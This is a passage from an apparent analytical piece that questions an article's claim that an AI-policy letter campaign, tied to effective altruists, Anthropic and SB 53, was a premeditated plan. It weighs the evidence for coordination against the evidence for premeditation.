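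Several facts are hard to reconcile with the idea of a plan. Obernolte's bill would have overridden much of SB 53, which EA-linked groups had helped pass. Sam Altman, who endorsed Amodei's essay, fell out with effective altruists when the board dismissed him in 2023. And 1,300 signatures are a lot for effective altruism to supply, given that the *Financial Times* could find only about 60 current and former Anthropic employees who had signed the movement's giving pledge.

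Two organisations helped run the letter and Coxon planned his announcement, so there was certainly some coordination, but campaigners of every kind do this. To show premeditation, the article would need evidence from before the July attack, such as a draft of the letter or a message setting out the sequence, but its timeline begins with the disclosure.
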